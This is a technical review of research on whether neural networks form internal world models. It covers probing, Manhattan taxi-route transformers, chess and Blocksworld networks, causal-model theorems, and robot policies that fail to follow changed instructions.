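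A probe can fail for many reasons. The researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or the wrong way of describing the target, as the first linear probes of Othello-GPT did by labelling discs black or white. A network can also pack so many features into the same activations that a linear probe cannot separate them. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy is "neither necessary nor sufficient evidence" for a linear representation. From weakest to strongest, the evidence supports the following claims:

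1. **A failed probe:** this kind of probe could not read this description of the fact from these activations. Repeated failures, across layers and with several descriptions, make it more likely that the information is absent, but they do not prove it.
2. **A successful probe with no baseline:** the input contains the information, and the network and the probe between them have made it readable.
3. **A probe that clearly beats a control task, an untrained network and a probe of the raw input:** training has made the information easier to read.
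4. **A probe that still works when the target varies separately from its usual companions, and in new conditions:** the activations encode the target itself, across the range tested. The network may still ignore it.
5. **An edit that changes behaviour as its content predicts, and does so more than random edits of the same size:** the network's behaviour depends on the encoding, at least in that context.
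6. **Performance that rises and falls with the accuracy of the encoding, more than with that of any rival:** using the encoding helps the system succeed at the task its training rewarded, which may differ from what the person giving the instruction wanted.

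## If behaviour breaks down in unfamiliar conditions, was the internal model missing?

When a small change to a task ruins a system's performance, the system may have no model of its surroundings, only habits that suited its training, or it may have a good model and fail to use it properly. People who study only what a system does often conclude that it never had a model. They could conclude this about the Breakout network that failed when its paddle moved a few pixels. Two groups of researchers have studied the same network and drawn opposite conclusions from its failures.

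In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to give directions in Manhattan. They converted taxi data into sequences that list an origin, a destination, compass directions such as N or SE, and an end marker, and trained the networks to predict the next item. The networks never see a street map, so they would have to infer from the rides how Manhattan's 4,580 intersections connect. Unlike Othello-GPT, they receive a simple instruction, the destination. Some trained on the shortest routes, some on the shortest under simulated traffic, and some on random walks.

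### Two tests for a hidden map

The networks did very well on the usual checks, and on test rides nearly 100 percent of their top predictions were legal turns. But Vafa and colleagues argue that legal next moves are little proof of an internal world model. If Connect 4 were played on a grid with 1,000 rows until every column was full, a program that picked columns at random would make a legal next move in more than 99 percent of positions, without any information about the board.

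Their own tests look further ahead. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, exactly the same continuations are legal after both. If two routes lead to different situations, some continuation is legal after one but not the other, though the difference may take several moves to appear. This gives two metrics:

- **Compression** uses two routes to the same situation. The researchers sample 30 continuations from the network after one route. The network passes if, after the other route, it still gives every item in every continuation a probability above 1 percent.
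- **Distinction** uses routes to two different situations and compares the continuations that should tell them apart with those that do so for the network. Precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that the network makes.

Vafa and colleagues also introduced detours by replacing some of a network's moves with other legal ones, always leaving a route to the destination. The last two columns give the share of valid rides when they replaced 1 or 75 percent of moves at random.

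| Training rides | Position read by a probe | Compression | Distinction (precision / recall) | 1% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.20 | 69% | 0% |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 / 0.24 | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 99% | 74% |

The random-walk network nearly always distinguished different situations, but half the time it failed to treat identical ones alike. The compression test, which measures the second ability, is strict. It uses 30 continuations of 60 moves each, which gives a network 1,800 chances to fail. If errors were independent, a network that got one prediction in 2,600 wrong would fail the test about half the time.

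The score also depends on the 1 percent threshold, which *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) criticizes as ad hoc. When Vafa and colleagues lowered the threshold to one in 10,000 in a smaller set of trials, the random-walk network's compression score rose from 0.46 to 0.79. At one in a million, the score reached 0.99, but distinction recall fell to 0.11. None of the thresholds they tried gave a perfect result on both tests.

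### The map with impossible streets

Vafa and colleagues then drew the map that each network's directions implied. They requested rides between 6,400 random pairs of intersections. Their algorithm drew real streets wherever a ride was legal and added a false street only when a ride took a turn that doesn't exist. The random-walk network's map had streets labelled northwest that headed east, and flyovers crossing other streets.

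The researchers tested whether the network had a good map but made occasional mistakes. They took correct rides and randomly changed one direction in some of them, matching the number of rides the network got wrong. The map reconstructed from these rides looked much more like Manhattan than the network's did. They concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map" and that this explained their trouble with detours.

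MIT's news article *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) went further and reported that detours caused all the navigation models to fail. It said that closing 1 percent of streets cut accuracy from nearly 100 percent to 67 percent. Those figures fit the shortest-route network, although the experiment replaced individual moves rather than closing streets. The random-walk network still produced valid rides 97 percent of the time when the researchers replaced half its moves at random.

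### Looking for the map inside

In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the activations of the large random-walk network, which has 48 layers with 1,600 activations each. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over many visits and subtracted the average for all intersections. This gave each intersection its own direction in activation space. By comparing activations on new rides with these averages, they could identify 99.6 percent of intersections at least 90 percent of the time.

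Vafa and colleagues' own probe had already read the taxi's position well, so decoding alone would not have settled the dispute. The more important evidence comes from an edit that Beckmann and colleagues call teleportation. Suppose the taxi is at intersection X, just south of its destination, and intersection T lies just west of it. The researchers edit the activations h at layer 11:

h′ = h + 1.5u_T − 1.5u_X

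Here u_T and u_X are the directions for the two intersections. If the network relies on this encoding, it should now go east instead of north. In 200 such scenes, it made the correct move for T 93 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent after edits with random intersections and 0 percent with no edit. Across the whole city, the edit worked in more than half of the scenes for 94 percent of intersections. All these scenes were one move from the destination, so the results show that the encoding guides the next turn, but not that the network uses it to plan whole routes.

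A map has to include how streets connect intersections, as well as the intersections themselves. Beckmann and colleagues tested in two ways whether the network encodes these connections. First, they inserted the direction representing one intersection, entered a move and checked which intersection's direction grew most. The correct intersection's direction grew most for 76.6 percent of 8,934 streets. They also trained a linear probe for each of the eight compass directions to predict where a move that way would lead. The probes were right 89.2 percent of the time at intersections left out of their training. The network therefore encodes both where the taxi is and what a move does, which together make a small predictive world model.

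The network seems to use that model to update a running estimate of its position at each step, rather than retrace the route from the start. When the researchers erased the position information from earlier steps of a ride of about 30 moves, their accuracy in reading the current intersection from the network fell from 99.8 to 14.8 percent. Erasing the record of the moves had little effect.

To reach its destination, the taxi must also choose among the legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues found a plane in activation space where the angle gives the bearing from the taxi to its destination, with a median error of 18 degrees. Setting this "goal compass" by hand made the taxi travel in the chosen direction. When they removed it, more than 99 percent of moves were still legal, but the taxi followed its instruction far less often. The share of rides that reached a destination 18 to 32 moves away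 fell from 94 to 23 percent.

### How a taxi with a good map gets lost

The network's errors are related to how it stores so many intersections. In a space with 1,600 dimensions, at most 1,600 directions can be at right angles to each other. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition and causes some interference. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the interference in these small networks is rare and slight when the features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Superposition therefore suits a street map, since a taxi can only be at one intersection at a time.

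Beckmann and colleagues extracted directions for 4,516 intersections and found that 244 dimensions contain 90 percent of their variance. The average angle between an intersection's direction and the nearest other one is only 48 degrees, so activating one intersection partly activates others. Let w be the strength of the signal for the true intersection, and c the cosine of the angle between its direction and that of a wrong one. The two scores are then:

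- true intersection: w
- wrong intersection: cw + noise

The noise is whatever else in the activations lies along the wrong direction. The wrong intersection scores higher than the right one if the noise exceeds (1 − c)w, where w is the signal. With c = 0.65, that threshold is 175 for a signal of 500 but only 88 for a signal of 250. Noise was typically around 56 in the mildest errors, and with thousands of wrong directions, some will have much more.

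Most of these errors are harmless because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. If the network mistakes one such intersection for another, its next move will still be legal, and it can then use its record of earlier positions to correct the mistake. Vafa and others criticized this kind of grouping in a 2025 study, but here it helps the taxi stay on real streets. When the signal weakens further, the network can confuse less similar intersections, and the taxi may turn into a street that isn't there.

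The signal is weakest when the taxi has already made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination. This hardly ever happens in rides like those used for training, which start a median of 9 moves from their destination. The random pairs used to reconstruct the map were a median of 32 moves apart. Only 5.4 percent of positions in such rides were both this late and this far from the destination, but they accounted for 57 percent of the illegal moves.

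This also weakens the control that Vafa and colleagues used. Changing a direction at random simulates an isolated mistake, whereas a model that has the taxi's position wrong may make several related ones. The long distances cannot explain the similar maps they got from pairs of intersections like those in training. But those maps combined 50,000 rides, so even an error rate just under 5 percent could have put more than 2,000 faulty rides on one map.

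Superposition is also only a partial explanation. Overlap with wrong intersections accounts for about half of the illegal moves in the rides between random pairs. In another 29 percent of those moves, the position signal was so degraded that the leading wrong intersection had almost no overlap with the true one. In the detour test, this share was 49 percent.

The compression test mostly detects the same loss of position. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes and found that the network encoded the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. Those pairs failed later, during the long continuations. When they kept the routes fixed and changed the destination from at most 4 moves away to more than 60, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. A high score can also mislead, since a barely trained network scored 0.40 although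 fewer than 2 percent of its rides stayed on real streets.

### Telling the network where it is

If the network's map is accurate and it only loses track of the taxi's position, supplying the correct position should help. Beckmann and colleagues added the direction representing the taxi's true intersection to the activations after every move. The share of rides that stayed on real streets rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent. Success in a hard version of the detour test, which usually forced the least likely legal move, rose from 63.1 to 71.9 percent.

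The edit therefore prevented about two-thirds of the illegal rides but only about a quarter of the detour failures. This is good evidence that the rest of the network can use a correct position when given one. The edit has little practical value as a repair, because the true position came from a real map of Manhattan. Most detour failures remained, so losing track of position may be only part of their cause.

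### Do other networks have a map too?

Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measurements to five networks. Two come from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, in which Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained narrower networks on the random walks. One of these two was also trained to predict its own next internal state. In the table, "intersections" is the share decoded with at least 90 percent accuracy, and "teleportation" is the share for which the edit worked in more than half of the scenes. The compass error is how far the taxi strayed from a direction the researchers imposed.

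| Network | Intersections | Teleportation | Streets (probe) | Compass error | Rides on real streets | Detour success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% | 26° | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% | 23° | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks, large | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% | 18° | 91.5% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, small | 99.7% | 88.5% | 81.9% | 17° | 96.7% | 77.5% |
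| Random walks, small, added task | 99.9% | 87.1% | 94.8% | 18° | 97.3% | 78.5% |

The small random-walk networks behave better than the large one, although their maps are about equally good. They lose track of their location less often. On long rides, the large network had the wrong intersection at 1.5 percent of steps, compared with 0.6 and 0.2 percent for the small ones. Size may not be the reason, because the large network went through its training data only once, while Teoh and colleagues trained the small ones for six passes after finding that performance was still improving after the first.

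Vafa and colleagues' conclusion may well be right for the networks trained on shortest routes. These networks score poorly on every measure of the map and fail almost completely on detours. They do keep track of direction, so they can head roughly the right way without reliably encoding the streets.

The 12.7 percent figure makes the shortest-route network look worse than it is, however, because it depends on how the researchers read the activations. In a separate experiment on that network, comparing activations with each intersection's average identified the current intersection 53.9 percent of the time, while a linear probe identified it 92.3 percent of the time. The activations therefore do contain the position. Although the probe decoded position more accurately, it was less effective for controlling the network. Edits along its directions made teleportation work in only 20.5 percent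 of scenes, compared with 35.5 percent for the directions based on averages.

Vafa and colleagues' distinction test is also somewhat unfair to networks trained on shortest routes. Such a network can correctly give a legal but wasteful turn a probability below 1 percent, and the test counts this as if the street were missing from the network's internal map. Nobody has yet traced the shortest-route network's failures step by step or tried to repair them, as Beckmann and colleagues did for random walks.

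A much smaller experiment also found a better map in a network trained on random walks. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, trained networks on 4×4 grids with new place names each time. By the eighth of its 12 layers, the network trained on random walks encoded position in a way that no longer depended on the list of past directions, and it predicted legal steps on larger 5×5 grids with 98.3 percent accuracy. A network trained to find shortest paths relied on the list of directions in every layer. It was perfect on its usual task but solved only 3.6 percent of paths that crossed a 5×5 grid from edge to edge. The two networks had different tasks as well as different data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of random exploration.

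A network with a better internal map does not always produce better routes. On ordinary trips, Vafa and colleagues' shortest-route network produced routes that were the shortest possible 97 percent of the time. The large random-walk network has the better map and reaches the requested place, but its routes wander as its training rides did. On trips of 10 to 25 moves, its successful rides averaged 3.7 times the shortest distance.

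### Map, position and steering

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Vafa and colleagues say that a network has recovered the world model if it can generate all the legal sequences and no others. By that standard the random-walk network fails, whatever is inside it, and the failure matters to anyone relying on its directions. But they also inferred that its internal map was incoherent, and Beckmann and colleagues have good evidence that this is wrong for this network. A map reconstructed from a network's outputs can't show whether the network's internal map is wrong or whether the network has an accurate map but tracks its position on it incorrectly.

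Having a map, locating oneself on it and steering by it can fail separately and develop at different times. Beckmann and colleagues followed a small random-walk network through 300,000 training steps. After 3,000 steps, it encoded the exact set of legal moves for 98 percent of intersections and its compass was nearly as accurate as it would ever be, but only 22 percent of intersections were decodable at the 90 percent standard. After 10,000 steps, that share was 71 percent, but fewer than half of the network's rides between random pairs stayed on real streets. A household robot could similarly encode the whole kitchen correctly but lose track of which drawer its hand is at, or identify the right drawer but have nothing that steers the hand there. In both cases, an observer would see the cup end up in the wrong place.

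Chess networks may represent the position correctly and still play illegal moves. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 networks on chess games, then played legal moves against them that were chosen to provoke illegal replies. Every network sometimes replied illegally. The one trained on 16 million human games seemed fairly robust, with an illegal reply in about 39 percent of games, but this rose to 86 percent when the games began with 60 random moves. They also chose moves to confuse a linear probe that read the board. In networks trained on the largest data sets, at least 80 percent of the resulting illegal replies were illegal even on the board that the probe decoded, so a wrong board cannot explain them.

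Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded board has no causal role in most of their networks. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they probed only the final layer and did not edit the encoded board. In the large taxi network, teleportation worked best at layer 11 of 48, and Karvonen changed a chess network's moves by editing its board. Making the same edits at earlier layers of Balogh and Jelasity's networks would test their conclusion more directly.

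## Do better internal representations make behaviour more robust when conditions change?

The taxi networks trained on random walks had better internal maps than those trained on shortest routes, and they coped better with detours. But their training data was also more varied, so the comparison can't show that the better maps caused the improvement. There is a theorem that robust behaviour implies an internal model, but it doesn't establish that a better model makes behaviour more robust.

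### Why adapting to new environments requires a causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent that does well under a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment. A causal model specifies which variables influence which, and how strongly, so it predicts what happens when someone changes a variable from outside, whereas a statistical model only describes which values tend to occur together.

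*General agents contain world models* uses two variables, X and Y, where X causes Y, to explain why adapting to new environments requires more than pursuing new goals does. Suppose X is whether the left drawer is latched and Y is whether its warning light is lit. The drawer is latched half the time, and the light agrees with the latch 90 percent of the time. These figures could be the same whether the latch switches on the light or the light's signal triggers an electronic latch. As long as none of the robot's actions directly sets the light or the latch, the robot can pursue any goal in this kitchen without learning which one causes the other, because it only has to predict their combined state.

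Now suppose someone forces the light to stay off and tells the robot they have done so. The robot must decide whether to fetch a key, which is worthwhile when the chance that the drawer is latched exceeds 30 percent. If the latch controls the light, that chance is still 50 percent, so the robot should fetch the key. If the light controls the latch, the chance is 10 percent, so it should not. The robot cannot learn which case it is in from data on the unaltered kitchen, however much it has.

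The proof reverses this reasoning to extract the model from the agent's decisions. Let p be the chance that the drawer is latched when only the light is forced off. If an experimenter forces the light off and also unlatches the drawer with probability q, that chance becomes (1 − q)p, and the best agent stops fetching the key once it falls below 0.3. If the agent stops at q = 0.4, then p = 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, so the latch controls the light. Richens and Everitt show that enough of these switching points determine the causal model of everything that affects the agent's success. An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, explains the intuition that to control an outcome despite disturbances, an agent has to take account of the outcome's direct causes, then the causes of those, and so on.

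The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The agent does well after outside changes to any variable in the environment, and after random mixtures of such changes.
- The agent knows what has changed. Adapting to unknown changes is harder, so it requires at least as much knowledge.
- The agent's decision does not alter the environment, as when a doctor on a new ward estimates patients' risks. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the result to agents whose actions do alter it.
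- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves, and the environment is not one of a few finely balanced exceptions.

When an agent is slightly worse than optimal, the error in the model extracted from it grows in proportion to the shortfall, and the model may lack weak causal links.

As with the theorem about goals, a lookup table with an entry for every shift would satisfy this one. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that anyone with an accurate causal model can work out good decisions for any of these shifts. But a network could contain the information in such a model without using it to compute its actions. So neither result implies that improving a network's representation will improve its behaviour.

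A robot usually isn't told what has changed. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* covers agents that must infer it from experience. Suppose two kitchens have identical-looking drawers, but one opens with a pull and the other with a push. A robot that does well in both must arrive at the drawer with different memories. Leaving out a discount for delay, the paper's bound is

distance between memories ≥ 1 − 2ε/(ρg)

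The distance is 0 if the two kitchens leave the robot with the same distribution of memories and 1 if the distributions never overlap. ε is how far the robot falls short of the best possible score, g is the score it loses by taking the wrong action at the drawer, and ρ is the chance that a good robot reaches the drawer. With ε = 0.05, g = 0.5 and ρ = 1, the distance is at least 0.8, so an ideal probe of the memory could identify the kitchen at least 90 percent of the time. This result gives probing a firmer basis than the theorems about policies do. However, a robot that only stored all its camera images would also pass the probing test.

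### Do new skills build on the world model?

If a network has learned a world model, we might expect it to use that model when it learns something new. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with an "inductive bias probe". Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalise from a few examples in one way rather than another. Unlike an ordinary probe, this test does not use the network's activations.

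For Othello, the researchers assign each board a 0 or a 1 at random, fine-tune a network on 100 labelled move sequences, and look at its answers for other sequences. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels. Two scores summarize the results, each scaled so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect:

- **Respecting state:** how consistently the network gives the same answer for two move sequences that lead to the same board.
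- **Distinguishing state:** how readily it gives different answers for sequences that lead to different boards.

A transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 and 0.62. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game had not made the network generalize according to the state of the board. On a much simpler task, tracking a position on a line of five places, the trained transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, although its top prediction was a legal move every time. An LSTM, an older kind of network that updates a running state at each step, scored higher, at 0.78 and 0.92.

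The Othello network seems to group boards by their legal moves. It distinguished boards with different legal moves (0.63) better than boards with the same ones (0.46). When the researchers fine-tuned networks to write out the whole board, the boards were often wrong but still implied the correct legal moves. This resembles the goal-relevant abstractions that language models formed in the container task. These results don't necessarily contradict the Othello interventions, because fine-tuning starts from a network whose last layers are organized around the next move, even if earlier layers encode every square. The second score also penalizes a learner for extending a label to similar boards, which is often sensible.

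In the physics experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a short formula that fitted its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. They ran the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When they used a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities instead of the transformer, the search produced Newton's law all five times.

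A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so the network could not have inferred the mass from positions alone. The researchers partly addressed this by including two correct forces from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data, which left only the effect of distance to account for. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the formula was still wrong. The network clearly did not extend its skill at predicting orbits to forces. The claim that it applied a different law to each sample is less well supported, because a formula search on inaccurate predictions will return an arbitrary result each time.

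Vafa and colleagues also report that networks with better scores did better on new Othello tasks, such as judging which colour has more discs, but their figures do not support this. They combined the scores into a ratio, respecting/(1 − distinguishing), and reported correlations with performance of between 0.46 and 0.97 without saying whether they were positive or negative. Correlations recalculated from the published scores are about the same size, but networks with higher ratios tended to perform worse. The largest correlations depend heavily on one untrained network with an extreme ratio.

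Training on moves did help with these tasks. It raised the transformer's accuracy at judging which colour has more discs from 75 to 96 percent. So what a network learns from predicting moves can help it answer questions about the board even when it does not generalize by board from a hundred examples.

### When probes and behaviour agree, and when they part

In chess, networks' internal representations of the board and their robustness improved together as training data increased. Balogh and Jelasity trained networks on 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random games. Against an opponent that moved at random, the share of games with an illegal reply fell from 95 to 85 to 67 percent. When the researchers chose moves to confuse the board probe, some of the illegal replies were legal on the decoded board, which means that the probe had the board wrong. The share of illegal replies for which this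 happened fell from 39 percent with the smallest data set to 14 percent with the largest.

Even the last of these networks was far from robust. On ordinary test games, at least 99.75 percent of its moves were legal. But it made an illegal move in 97 percent of games against an opponent that always chose the legal move most likely to provoke one. Many networks also became suddenly unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the limit in the training data. The rules for moving pieces do not depend on how long a game has lasted, so these networks must have relied on more than the position.

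Probe results and behaviour diverged in a study of planning. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned the language model Gemma 2 on Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks by moving one block at a time. The model reads the starting arrangement and the goal, then writes a plan. They compared three kinds of training plan: random walks, random walks that never return to an earlier arrangement, and efficient plans from a conventional solver. Each model was trained on the same number of plans, with three to five blocks, and nearly always solved new problems of that size.

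For all three, a linear probe could tell valid actions from invalid ones with an F1 score of about 1. F1 combines the share of valid actions that the probe finds with the share of its "valid" verdicts that are right. The researchers also checked how often a model's output gave every valid next action a higher probability than every invalid one, and tested the models on problems with more blocks:

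| Training plans | Valid actions all ranked first | Goal reached, 6 blocks | Goal reached, 8 blocks | Only valid actions, 6 blocks | Only valid actions, 10 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 80% | 0% | 0% | 72% | 58% |
| Random walks, no returns | 36% | 53% | 6% | 53% | 4% |
| Solver's plans | 9% | 59% | 14% | 64% | 10% |

The probe does not distinguish the three models, and the ranking test puts them almost in reverse order of their success on larger problems. The model trained on the solver's plans may recognize valid actions despite its low ranking score. A model trained on efficient plans learns to give almost no probability to valid actions that don't help reach the goal, and the probe shows that the network still represents the difference between valid and invalid actions.

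The random-walk model followed the rules more often than the others on larger problems but never reached the goal. It was trained on plans that had at most five steps and often doubled back, so it probably learned little about working towards a distant goal. Short plans also offer fewer chances to break a rule. Representing which moves are possible is different from choosing the ones that lead to the instructed goal, as with the taxi's map and compass.

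Emami and colleagues found that the validity probe still worked well with six to ten blocks, even for the random-walk model. But their procedure discards plans that contain an invalid action, which would exclude many plans at these sizes, so the probe may have been tested mostly on easier cases. They also conclude that training on plans with broader coverage generally improves results on unfamiliar problems. Models trained on random walks without returns were far better at reaching goals than those trained on ordinary random walks, but models trained on the solver's plans did at least as well.

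### Changing the representation on purpose

Different training data can change many things in a network at once. A better test keeps the data fixed and changes what training requires of the representation. Teoh and colleagues did this with the random taxi rides. A transformer can look back at every earlier move, so nothing forces it to condense the ride into a summary such as the current intersection. Their method, next-latent prediction, adds a small second network that receives the transformer's final activations hₜ and the next move xₜ₊₁, and predicts the following activations:

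training loss = error in next move + λ × distance between predicted and actual hₜ₊₁

The weight λ sets how much the second task matters. A third term, left out here, compares the moves implied by the predicted and actual activations. Teoh and colleagues prove that if training drives the errors to their minimum, hₜ becomes a "belief state", a summary that predicts the future as well as the full history does. The second network is needed only during training.

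They compared this method with ordinary training and two methods that predict several future moves. All four used the same rides:

| Training task | Compression test | Dimensions used | Rides on real streets | Success with 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next move | 0.65 | 160 | 97.0% | 85% |
| Several moves, separately | 0.64 | 58 | 98.1% | 95% |
| Several moves, jointly | 0.32 | 216 | 97.1% | 87% |
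| Next move and next activations | 0.71 | 53 | 98.7% | 95% |

"Dimensions used" estimates how many directions the activations effectively occupy. Next-latent prediction came first or equal first on every measure, and more varied data cannot explain that. But predicting several moves separately handled detours just as well, with no gain on the compression test. The method with by far the worst compression score still handled detours slightly better than ordinary training. The gain in robustness may therefore come from a richer training signal, or from using fewer dimensions, as the two best methods both do.

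The later measurements by Beckmann and colleagues also suggest a weak link. Adding next-latent prediction made their street probe much more accurate but raised success in their harder detour test by only one percentage point.

The method had larger effects on some other tasks. In Countdown, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 33 percent to between 55 and 59 percent, though predicting eight moves separately reached 57 percent. But in a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, the average score on eight standard tests rose only from 58.8 to 59.2 percent.

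A more direct approach is to reward a network for being easy to probe. Zahorodnii (2025), in *Improving World Models Using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes*, used Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flaps through gaps between pipes. A recurrent network received distance measurements and learned to predict the next ones. Zahorodnii added a term to the training loss:

total loss = prediction error + λ × error of linear probes for the bird's height, speed and angle

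Prediction improved as λ rose to 64, the highest value tested, even though the extra demand could have competed with it. The gain was roughly equivalent to doubling the network's size. Features that the added term did not cover, such as the pipes' position, also became easier to decode.

When Zahorodnii cut the network off from new measurements and let it continue from its own predictions, the added term reduced the drift while the bird flew from one pair of pipes to the next, but not while it passed through a pair. The results were similar for games played by a skilled program, like those in training, and for games with random actions. The experiment measured only prediction, and no agent used the improved network to play, so it doesn't show whether the bird would hit fewer pipes. The added term also gave the network facts about the game that the ordinary version never received, which could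 account for much of the gain.

Balogh and Jelasity tried the same idea in chess and did measure behaviour. They trained half of their 24 networks both to predict moves and to make the board decodable by a linear probe. They concluded that the extra training has a negligible effect on whether the networks follow the rules, which is fair for most of the data sets. For example, with 10 million random games, their strongest opponent provoked an illegal reply in 97 percent of games without the extra training and 98 percent with it.

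The networks trained on 16 million human games are a partial exception. After 60 random opening moves, the strongest opponent's success rate fell from 86 to 80 percent with the board training, and a randomly moving opponent's fell from 50 to 34 percent. Balogh and Jelasity tested only these networks on unfamiliar openings, with one training run for each version, so the difference may not hold for other networks. But the difference appears in positions that memorized sequences do not cover, where a better representation of the board should matter most.

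The effect may have been small elsewhere because of where the probe was placed. Balogh and Jelasity attached it to the last layer, after which the network only converts activations into a move. They found that changes to the activations that would improve the decoded board were almost perpendicular to changes that would improve the move. Unrelated directions in a 768-dimensional layer are typically almost perpendicular, so the board and move representations apparently had little in common there. The network could make the board decodable by storing a copy that played no part in choosing moves. Training the same probe on a middle layer would allow later layers to use the board information it made decodable.

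### Is it the representation or the data?

Varied training data could produce both a good representation and robust behaviour without the first causing the second. Random walks train a taxi network to continue after pointless turns, which is almost exactly what the detour test requires. The network might have learned to recover from these turns even with a poor internal map.

The effect sizes are consistent with a large role for data. In the hardest detour test of the original taxi study, the random-walk network beat the networks trained on shortest routes by 74 percentage points. For the planners, removing returns from the random walks raised success with six blocks from 0 to 53 percent, while the validity probe's score stayed near its maximum. Adding a second training task with the data held fixed has improved robustness less. The gain was almost nothing in most of the chess networks, up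 to 10 percentage points in the taxi networks, and up to about 15 points in the chess networks trained on 16 million human games.

This comparison probably understates what representations contribute. A probe that already scores close to 1 cannot show further improvement, and the planners may have differed in ways that the validity probe did not measure. Changing the training task also does not necessarily change the part of the representation that limits behaviour. A cleaner design would vary the data and the training task independently, for instance by adding next-latent prediction to networks trained on shortest routes. If the map improved but the networks still failed on detours, practice would be the better explanation of robustness.

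Editing a trained network's representation avoids the confound, because the data and the weights stay the same. When Beckmann and colleagues supplied the taxi's true position, most of the illegal rides disappeared, along with some of the detour failures. This is evidence that a more accurate representation can make behaviour more robust, and it is stronger evidence than any comparison between networks. The edit helped where the network had lost track of the taxi's position, but it would not help a planner that represents every valid move and has not learned which of them lead to the goal.

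## Do robot policies encode the object they are told to pick up and still take another?

Robot policies allow a more direct test of whether a network acts on what it represents, because researchers can change the instruction without changing the scene and see which object the robot takes. They have tested two kinds of policy this way. A vision-language-action model (VLA) maps camera images and a written instruction to movements. A world action model (WAM) builds on a video-prediction model and learns to predict future images and actions together.

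### Why ordinary success rates hide the problem

Suppose a robot policy learns from demonstrations in many kitchens, and in one of them the demonstrators only ever put the blue cup in the drawer. The policy can learn to take the blue cup whenever the robot is in that kitchen. It will then pass every test that asks for the blue cup there, whether or not it has processed the instruction.

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, measured how far such habits can go by training a VLA with the instructions hidden. On 24 simulated tabletop tasks it succeeded 44.6 percent of the time, compared with 47.8 percent for a version trained with instructions. They then did the same with LIBERO, a widely used benchmark of simulated tasks in four groups:

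| LIBERO group | Trained without instructions | Trained with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

In the first three groups each scene belongs to one task, so the scene gives the task away. In Goal, several tasks share a scene, and a policy without instructions has to guess. Lian and colleagues explain the difference with Bayes' rule:

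p(action | scene, instruction) = p(action | scene) × p(instruction | scene, action) / p(instruction | scene)

If the scene determines the instruction, both terms of the fraction equal 1 and only p(action | scene) remains. Lian and colleagues conclude that ordinary training on such data prevents a policy from learning any dependence on the instruction. That is a little too strong, since a policy could carry over what it learned about words elsewhere, but training on such data does not reward it for doing so.

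If a policy scores high on a test without instructions, that shows only that the test doesn't require them. To find out whether a policy trained with instructions follows them, researchers need counterfactual pairs, meaning two different instructions for the same scene. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) introduced such a benchmark, LIBERO-CF, which uses LIBERO scenes for 50 feasible tasks that training covered rarely or never. It scores success separately from "grounding", which only requires the gripper to touch the instructed object. The separate scores help distinguish a failure to follow the instruction from a failure to grasp, as when a robot touches the right cup but drops it.

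### Naming a different object in the same scene

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested two VLAs (π0.5 and GR00T N1.7) and two WAMs (FastWAM and LingBot-VA) in ten LIBERO scenes. Each scene had six objects, one of which was the usual target. They replaced the target's name in instructions such as "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket" with the name of another object in the scene. Every object was visible, within reach and present in the training data. They repeated the experiment with the VLAs on real robots in six scenes. They counted an attempt when the robot clearly went for an object.

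| Policy | Attempts at instructed object | Attempts at usual object | Task completed with instructed object | Task completed with usual object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% | 11.5% | 69.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% | 0.5% | 90.9% |
| FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% | 0.0% | 95.0% |
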